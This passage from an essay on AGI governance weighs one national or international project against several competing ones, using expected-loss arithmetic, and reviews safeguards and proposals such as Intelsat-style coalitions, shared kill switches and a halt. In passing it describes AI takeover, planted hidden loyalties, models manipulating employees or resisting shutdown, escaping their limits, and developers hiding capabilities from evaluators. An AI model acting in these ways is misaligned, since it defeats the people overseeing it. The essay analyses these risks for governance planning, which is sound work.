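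The same dependence makes it risky to change one input at a time, as the table of Hadshar and Davidson's doubts does. Suppose regulation fails, and takeover risk under several projects rises to just above 0.145. According to the table, one project should now be the better choice. But if regulation failed because officials were incompetent or corrupt, they would probably also run the merged project badly. If that raised its *q* to 0.20, several projects would still be better, with a loss of about 0.235 compared with 0.28 for one project.

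Treating linked events as independent can also distort the estimate of a single risk. A commenter on Forethought's note supposed that a hacker had a 50 per cent chance of robbing one central project. With three projects to attack, the hacker's effort would be split, so the chance against each might fall to 33 per cent. The commenter treated the three attempts as independent and got a 70 per cent chance that at least one would succeed. The commenter admitted that the numbers were made up, but the assumption of independence matters more. If all three companies relied on the same vulnerable software, the attempts might succeed or fail together, and the chance would be only 33 per cent. Merging the projects could therefore look better for infosecurity if the attempts are independent, and worse if they are fully linked. The assumption is easy to miss, and the usual sign of the mistake is that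 probabilities are multiplied together with no explanation of why the events would be independent.

Estimates from people with a stake in the answer need separate checking. A company that wants to stay independent has a reason to report a low takeover risk under competition, and an agency that hopes to run a national project has a reason to report a low risk of abuse. Either could be right. If a conclusion depends on a number that outsiders cannot check, a reader can substitute an opponent's number and see whether the conclusion changes.

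Advocacy causes a similar problem even when nobody has money at stake. *AI centralization and the One Ring* describes the dangers of a single project. It calls itself "deliberately a one-sided exploration" and accepts that centralising may still be the best option available. The post helps identify ways *q* could rise, but someone who estimated *q* from it alone would probably put it too high, just as someone who read only about accidents caused by racing would probably overestimate *t*.

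False precision is the hardest mistake to avoid here, because the formula gives an answer to any number of decimal places. In case 3 with *b* at 0.5, one project has the lower loss, 0.168 against 0.171. Raising its takeover risk from 0.08 to 0.085, or its *q* from 0.15 to 0.16, reverses the result, and nobody can estimate either number that accurately. Rounding both losses to 0.17 describes the result more fairly.

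Ranges are more informative than single estimates. For someone who thinks *b* could be anywhere from 0.3 to 1, case 3 favours one project at the bottom of the range, by 0.141 to 0.163, and several projects at the top, by 0.193 to 0.235. That person can't yet tell whether the merger is a good idea, and a more exact estimate of *t* would help less than a better idea of what a dictator with AGI would do.

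## Choosing structures and safeguards that lower more than one risk

Some safeguards lower more than one risk no matter who builds AGI, and together they can matter as much as the number of projects. In case 3 with *b* at 1, the expected loss is 0.193 with several projects and 0.235 with a single project. Suppose, as an illustration, that better safeguards cut takeover risk by a quarter and power-grab risk by a third under both structures. The losses would then fall to 0.154 and 0.172, respectively. A single project with the better safeguards would have a lower expected loss than several projects without them, and the gap between the structures would shrink from about 0.04 to 0.02.

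### Sorting the safeguards

Davidson thinks work against human power grabs rarely makes AI takeover more likely. If nobody could use AGI to dominate everyone else, developers would have less to gain from reaching it first and less to fear from coming second, so they would race less. Misaligned AI might also need human allies, and could win them by offering ambitious people more power. Controls on how people gain power would make that harder.

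He makes an exception for merging the projects, which he guesses would lower the risk from misaligned AI but raise the risk of human takeover. The table sorts some common measures the same way, though its entries are judgements.

| Measure | AI takeover | Proliferation | Power grab | How it could backfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audits for hidden aims and loyalties | Lower | Little change | Lower | People trust a model that fooled the audit |
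| Security against theft of weights | Slightly lower | Lower | Little change | Secrecy hides misconduct |
| Security against tampering with weights | Lower | Little change | Lower | Urgent repairs take longer |
| Outside evaluators | Lower | Possibly higher | Lower | Spies have more people to bribe |
| Clear rules for AI in armies and ministries | Lower | Little change | Lower | Officials drop the rules in a crisis |
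| Openness about capabilities and computing power | Usually lower | Little change | Lower | Rivals learn how close the race is |
| Merging the projects | Possibly lower | Possibly lower | Higher | Foreign rivals speed up |

Audits lower two risks because the same tests can catch both aims that arose in an AI by accident and loyalties that someone planted in it. The auditors' independence matters more for planted loyalties, since whoever planted them may also have hired the auditors. Under the White House accord, each company hires its own auditor, which is reasonable for finding accidental aims but works poorly if the chief executive planted the loyalty.

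Rules against tampering also lower both risks. If no employee can change a training run alone, it will be harder for an insider to add a hidden loyalty and for a misaligned model to pass its aims to its successor by manipulating an employee.

Infosecurity and openness are compatible because they concern different information. A developer can keep its weights and training methods secret while telling the public what its models can do and what it uses its computing power for. If nobody could explain what a tenth of its chips were running, outsiders would want to know, whether the cause was a rogue system or a rogue director. Davidson accepts that someone who trusted one company to win the race and solve alignment might prefer it to work in secret, but he doesn't think any company deserves that trust.

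### Obedience and refusal

Rules for high-stakes use must specify what an AI system should do when the person in charge gives an unlawful order, and reducing one of the two risks here can increase the other. AI that always obeys its overseers keeps the risk of AI takeover low, but a would-be dictator could use it as his army. AI that acts on its own view of what is right could stop him, but it could also decide that its overseers are breaking the law and resist when they try to switch it off.

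Much of this conflict goes away if a system refuses only by declining to act. A military system could decline to fire on a crowd of voters and still let people inspect it, retrain it or shut it down, without deceiving anyone or seizing anything to block the order. This stops a plotter who needs the system's labour, but not one who can retrain it first. The power to change what the system will refuse therefore has to be shared among several institutions that are unlikely to plot together.

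Courts can take months to decide whether an order is lawful, but a drone has only seconds to decide whether to follow it. A short list of forbidden acts, such as arresting legislators or hiding instructions from auditors, would be easier to test than a general duty to obey the law. But the list would not cover tactics that a plotter thought of and its drafters did not.

Shutdown is harder still. If a president can switch off every government AI system, he can switch off the ones that protect the legislature's network at the start of a coup. Giving the legislature and the courts their own systems, with their own switches, would prevent that, but then nobody could shut everything down at once if the systems turned out to be misaligned.

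The amount of takeover risk worth accepting for such protection depends on the starting point. With *t* and *q* both at 0.10, *x* at zero and *b* at 1, the expected loss is 0.19. If training in refusal cuts *q* to 0.06, it lowers the expected loss as long as *t* stays below about 0.138. Passive refusal seems unlikely to raise takeover risk by nearly four percentage points, but an AI that actively fights coups might.

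### One project that only trains and tests

A single project could hold less power if it did fewer things. Forethought suggests limiting it to pre-training and safety testing, and requiring it to share near-frontier models with private companies. The companies would adapt these models and compete to sell services. They could not train rival base models, but they could expose faults in the project's models. The government could close the project, and the project could hold back a model that failed safety tests.

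This should lower *t*, because no domestic rival would be close behind. It should also keep *q* lower than it would be under a full monopoly, since the project would have no customers of its own, no monopoly profits and no say over what people used the models for.

If each company receives a copy of the weights, thieves have several more targets, and *x* rises. Giving the companies access through the project's servers leaves thieves with only one target, but it also lets the project's leaders cut off every company when they need to.

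Restricting the project to pre-training is also hard to enforce. The project has to train a model to do AI research to find out whether it can, and it would want such models for its own work anyway. Its most capable systems would therefore run inside the project before any company could use them, giving the project the exclusive access that makes a monopoly dangerous. An outside body would have to monitor what those systems were doing, which is harder than checking that the project sells nothing.

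### Competing companies that must share or ask permission

Governments could instead keep several companies developing AGI and limit how far one can pull ahead. Besides the weight-sharing rule already described, Forethought suggests making the leader sell cheap access to models close to its best. This stops the leader from hoarding capabilities or charging monopoly prices, but it can still withdraw access, whereas it can't take back weights that rivals already hold. Sharing weights therefore protects better against a power grab, though it protects less well against theft.

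Neither duty stops anyone from training a dangerous model, and both keep rivals close, which could raise *t*. Forethought's other suggestion addresses this by requiring companies to get a central body's approval before training significantly more capable AI. The body could stop every company from doing such training, but each company would keep its own weights and experts and could challenge the body in public or in court.

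In the earlier illustration, six projects had a *t* of 0.13, a *q* of 0.05 and an expected loss of 0.174. If central approval cut *t* to 0.10 but raised *q* to 0.06 by giving officials some power over the companies, the loss would fall to 0.154. Merging the six projects into two gave about the same loss, but central approval would not require a merger.

The body could fail by being slow, or by granting approval to the president's friends. Published tests and a right of appeal would help reduce favouritism, but probably wouldn't make the body faster.

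A limit on computing power would also miss a company that finds a better method and so needs no larger training run. *The International AGI Project Series* (Forethought, 2026) describes a narrower approach for international projects, which would restrict the most dangerous abilities, above all AI research, and encourage helpful ones such as forecasting. Companies would have less reason to resist this approach. Forethought is unsure whether it is technically feasible, and this is a serious doubt because a model that writes excellent software already has most of the abilities needed for AI research.

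### Intelsat for AGI

MacAskill has drafted the most detailed plan for a coalition, in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than human experts. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand would found the project with the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to the chip supply chain. He leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join later.

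The United States would get 52 per cent of the equity, and the other eight founders would share 15 per cent. All countries in good standing, meaning those that neither attack members nor train frontier models without permission, would share 10 per cent. Other governments and companies could buy the remaining 23 per cent in stages, but companies would get no votes.

Votes are proportional to equity. Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions need two thirds of the vote and, according to MacAskill's summary, the consent of two thirds of the founders (six of the nine). Major decisions include when to deploy a model, when to release its weights, and what limits to put on its constitution, the document that sets out how it should behave and whom it should obey. One such limit would forbid the model from being loyal to any single country or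 person.

The project would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, and hire one or more existing companies to do the work. Members would ban frontier training elsewhere. Half of the data centres would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. All would have kill switches available to the leaders of every founding country. If the technology allows, the project would encrypt the weights and split them among the founders, so that nobody could unlock them without six of the nine founders.

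The plan should lower *t* by giving the project enough of a lead to pause, and *x* by combining a ban on outside training with strong security. But more countries would have access to secrets, which MacAskill counts against the plan. He expects these checks to make *q* lower than under a purely American project. He is less sure how the plan compares with well-regulated companies, and lists bureaucracy and concentration of power among his main hesitations. He has since become more hesitant, partly because he now thinks ordinary commercial incentives might solve alignment.

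### Would the checks bind the United States?

The answer differs from one decision to the next.

| What the US government might want to do | What stands in its way | Could it act alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Set the budget | A simple majority | Yes |
| Deploy a model or change whom it obeys | Two thirds of votes and, in the summary, six founders | Possibly, under the draft treaty |
| Block action against itself for breaking the treaty | The others need two thirds of votes to act | Yes |
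| Unlock a stored copy of the weights | Six of the nine founders | No |
| Keep using data centres it has seized | The other founders' kill switches | Only if it can disable them |

The second row depends on a difference between the summary and the draft treaty in the note's appendix. The draft requires two thirds of the vote for a major decision but leaves out the summary's rule about founders. Companies cannot vote, and at first nobody will have bought the last 23 per cent of shares. If the treaty counted these non-voting and unsold shares in the total, the United States would need nearly 15 points from others, which would be a real check. If it did not, the United States would hold 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5 per cent, and could pass major decisions by itself until other governments had bought slightly more than one of the 23 points. The founders' rule therefore matters most at the start, and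 the treaty should include it.

The problem in the third row is worse, because no distribution of shares fixes it. Enforcing the agreement is a major decision, and the other members can never get more than 48 per cent of the vote against the United States. The draft would need a rule that a member accused of a breach cannot vote on the matter.

Splitting the weights protects stored copies, but to run a model, the project has to put the pieces together on working chips, half of which would be in the US. If the US government took over a running data centre, it might not need anyone's permission to unlock the weights.

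If any founder could use the kill switches alone, New Zealand could halt the world's only AGI project, and so could a hacker who had broken into New Zealand's government. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) describes a better version, in which data centres keep running only while enough countries regularly send signed messages. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, at least six countries would have to stay silent to stop the data centres. But a country that controls a data centre might find a way to fake the messages or remove the device that checks them.

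Even if the United States kept only its own half of the chips, the loss might not deter it. If effective computing power grew tenfold a year, losing half would set the project back by less than four months. The Dutch could refuse to sell the machines that make advanced chips, but that would take years to do serious damage, and an intelligence explosion might be over by then.

These checks would therefore restrain a US government that valued its alliances, but perhaps not one that had decided to break them. They could still lower *q* a good deal. Without the founders' rule, a president would lose little by trying to make the project's models obey him personally. Under the rule, he would need to persuade five foreign governments or openly seize the data centres, which would give everyone some warning.

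The plan is temporary, and its members would have to agree on definitive arrangements within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. MacAskill's precedent, Intelsat, is encouraging. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States held 60.1 per cent of the votes under the interim agreements of 1964, and important decisions needed its votes plus another 12.5 per cent. Those agreements provided for new negotiations, which began in 1969, and from 1973 the definitive agreements capped the American share at 40 per cent.

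But the United States could not have used a satellite network to overpower its partners. In the years after AGI, the United States might no longer need them, and the draft doesn't specify what happens if the talks fail. Negotiating well before AGI would preserve more of the allies' bargaining power. There is also a good reason to wait. As Forethought argues in its note on world government, people will design better institutions once they have thought longer and have AGI to help them. A treaty could get some of both benefits by setting a fallback now, such as cutting the American share to 40 per cent if the members cannot agree.

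### A company that anyone can own

Bostrom thinks the world could reach similar goals with ordinary company law. In his open global investment model, one or more companies build AGI and sell shares to people and governments everywhere, including rivals of the host country, perhaps up to 20 per cent for any one of them. The US government regulates the companies and can block a dangerous product or halt development. It also promises not to nationalise the companies, tax them punitively or force foreign shareholders to sell. Bostrom presents the model as a more complete form of what already exists. In a later preface, he explains that he developed it so that people could compare it with other options, not because he was strongly convinced by it.

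He wants the company and the government to each hold a partial veto over the other. The government could stop an unsafe model, but trying to seize the company would anger investors at home and abroad. Other countries could seize any data centres on their territory or use shared kill switches. This should lower *q* compared with nationalisation. It might also lower *t* slightly, because a Chinese official or investor who owned part of an American company would have less reason to race against it.

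Bostrom also argues that the model is fairer than a US national project, which would exclude 95.8 per cent of humanity. He compares them using the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). Even if every American had an equal stake in a national project, its global coefficient would be about 0.96. He estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for stock ownership. Both figures indicate extreme inequality, and neither measures who would control the AI.

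Control could be much more concentrated than ownership. Bostrom imagines how a company might separate votes from profits by issuing shares with one, ten or a thousand votes each. If the founders held 1 per cent of the shares, with a thousand votes each, and everyone else had ordinary shares, the founders would have 91 per cent of the votes. He would like votes to be widely spread too, but founders seldom give them up voluntarily.

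The two vetoes are in deeper tension, because stronger protection against seizure of the company makes it harder for a government to act when the company itself becomes dangerous. Bostrom expects regulation to be too slow for an intelligence explosion and suggests placing officials inside the company, or even forming a public-private partnership. Either would reassure people who fear the company but might alarm the foreign investors whose confidence the model depends on.

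The model leaves *x* roughly unchanged. Its effect on *t* depends on how many companies there are, which Bostrom leaves open. Several companies would keep racing. A single company with official backing could slow down near the critical point, but it would pose most of the dangers of a monopoly.

### Consortium, sabotage and shared off-switches

All of these plans leave some other country free to build AGI. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, by Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), instead proposes making one international consortium the only body in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. It would work in a highly secure facility in a neutral place such as Singapore. Member states would forbid all other large training runs and make cloud-computing companies enforce the ban. The consortium would first try to build provably safe systems that matched existing models. If it couldn't, it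 would stop and wait for a breakthrough.

On paper this improves *t* and *x* more than any other structure that still builds AGI. *Taking control* (2023), which backs the same idea, emphasises that a global cap on computing power would let the consortium's researchers work without a race. The member states could stop outsiders, but it is much less clear who could stop the consortium's own leaders, who would control the world's only advanced AI. So *q* depends almost entirely on rules that nobody has written yet. Hausenloy and colleagues also leave aside whether states would agree to the ban and how to enforce it.

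Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang assume that states will not trust each other that far. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* argues that a race for AI dominance endangers every state and that voluntary pauses by industry cannot change this. In their plan, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, great powers watch each other's AI projects and threaten to sabotage any that might let one of them dominate the rest. The sabotage would start with cyberattacks and could escalate to missile strikes on data centres. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* adds measures against proliferation and more investment in American chipmaking.

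Here the great powers can stop each other, but small countries can't stop anyone. The threat of being stopped could lower *t* by discouraging reckless speed, and could lower the part of *q* that comes from one national project overpowering the world. It would do little to prevent a president from using modest, obedient AI to seize power in his own country alone.

The plan's weak point is that a government could strike because of a false alarm. Suppose a rival makes a real bid for dominance in 5 per cent of years. If spies detect 80 per cent of real bids and raise a false alarm in 10 per cent of the other years, about 70 per cent of alarms will be false. These figures are invented, but when real bids are rare and spying is imperfect, many alarms will be false. A missile strike on a nuclear power's territory could start a war worse than the project it was meant to stop.

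The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, a 2026 proposal, tries to combine a consortium with deterrence. An international organisation would gather most of the world's frontier computing power in a few remote sites and develop AI there. It could punish a state by cutting off that state's access to the organisation's models. Members could vote to switch off the computing power, with an illustrative threshold of about 30 per cent. States with the means could also bomb the sites as a last resort, which is one reason the sites would be far from cities.

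The low threshold is the best part of the design. It makes stopping much easier than starting, so a captured organisation could not protect itself with a bare majority. However, 30 per cent of the members could also use the threat of a stop to extract concessions from the rest. The design's main problem is getting started, since the United States and China would have to move their most valuable machines to places they had agreed others could bomb.

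### A halt

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit, thinks governments should halt work on superintelligence by international agreement until someone knows how to make it safe. In its view nobody knows how yet, and anyone who builds it with methods like today's will very probably kill everyone, so the argument about who should build it is misplaced.

If MIRI is right about *t*, a halt is easy to justify. Both examples here assume that *x* is 0 and *b* is 1. Someone who puts *t* at 0.95 no matter who builds AGI should accept a halt that cuts it to 0.20, even if enforcement raises *q* to 0.50, because the expected loss falls from more than 0.95 to 0.60. Someone who starts with a *t* of 0.10 and a *q* of 0.05 should be much more careful, because a halt that cut *t* to 0.05 would be worthwhile only if *q* stayed below 0.10.

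Enforcing a limit on computing power could raise *q*, because the limit has to tighten as methods improve. In 2023 Hausenloy and colleagues suggested banning training runs above 10^24 operations, and cited an estimate that fewer than 100 organisations could gather enough chips for a state-of-the-art model. MacAskill's draft treaty of 2026 sets the limit at 10^27, a thousand times higher. If the computing power needed for a given ability fell to a third of its previous level each year, a model that takes 10^27 operations today would take about 4 × 10^24 in five years. Inspectors who began by visiting a few giant data centres would end up monitoring universities and ordinary companies, the spread of surveillance that Herd warned about.

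The danger is smaller if the inspectors have no AGI of their own. A consortium that builds advanced AI while banning everyone else from doing so has both the power to enforce the ban and an AI it could use as a weapon. An inspectorate that can only find and shut down training runs would be of little use to a dictator, though it might still need strong AI to catch violators. Chip controls also work better than surveillance of people as long as only a few factories can make the chips.

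The halt could also fail by ending at the wrong time. If secret projects continued, the least careful state might build AGI first. A ban in only one country, such as the Sanders and Casar bill, has this problem from the first day. A slowdown is less demanding, and a government that already approved training runs centrally could impose one by approving fewer of them. The companies' pauses in 2026 lasted weeks, so even a six-month coordinated slowdown would give alignment researchers much more time than competition has so far allowed.

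### Deciding before the evidence arrives

A government that cannot tell which structure is best can still improve the one it is likely to get. Forethought recommends this, and cites work on hidden loyalties and infosecurity as useful whichever structure emerges. For the United States in December 2026, the likely structure is several private companies under light supervision. Independent auditors and a body with the power to refuse a training run would make that structure safer now, and Congress would want both in a national project if it created one.

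It also makes sense to avoid steps that nobody can undo. Congress could merge five companies next year if it had to, but it might not be able to split up a single project that already had AGI and resisted. Publishing the weights of a dangerous model is just as permanent. Both points favour keeping several closed projects while the evidence is poor, unless an intelligence explosion is so near that it will soon be too late to merge them safely.

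Time limits help for the same reason. If an emergency arrangement carried a 10 per cent chance of serious abuse each year, the chance would be 19 per cent over two years and 65 per cent over ten. An arrangement should therefore lapse unless the legislature renews it, so that anyone who wants to keep the power has to win a vote. A project strong enough to ignore the legislature could also ignore the deadline, so the deadline should fall early.

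Forethought's series includes a proposal that the United States pause frontier development for a month when AI crosses capability thresholds agreed in advance, and convene other countries to draft treaties on the problems of an intelligence explosion. A month is very short for a treaty, and Forethought is unsure whether enforcement would work. But both the meeting and a merger would go better if governments had already prepared drafts.

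Triggers could cover the choice of structure as well. The ones below are suggestions, and the exact thresholds would need testing.

| Evidence | What it would justify |
|---|---|
| Models keep escaping their limits, and companies resume training because rivals have not stopped | Central approval of training runs, then a merger if companies evade it |
| Test attacks by government hackers succeed against every company and fail against a government site | Moving the weights to government sites, with the companies still separate |
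| One company's internal models pull far ahead of anything its rivals have | Compulsory sharing of access or weights |
| Open models match the frontier in dangerous biology within a few months | Spending on defences in place of a merger to stop proliferation |
| Officials ask a project to remove refusals of unlawful orders, or block its auditors | Splitting the project, or giving other institutions their own copies of its models |
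| Tests reliably find hidden aims that experts have planted in the strongest models | Fewer restrictions on competing projects |

Lawmakers need to choose the thresholds before they know whom a trigger will hurt. Afterwards, the leading company will argue that its lead does not count, and a president who controls a national project will claim that the auditors were a security risk. Developers may also hide a capability to avoid setting off a trigger, so outside evaluators with access to internal models should do the measuring. MacAskill would let an expert committee decide whether a project had reached AGI. The same committee could judge the other triggers, as long as neither the companies nor the president could dismiss its members.
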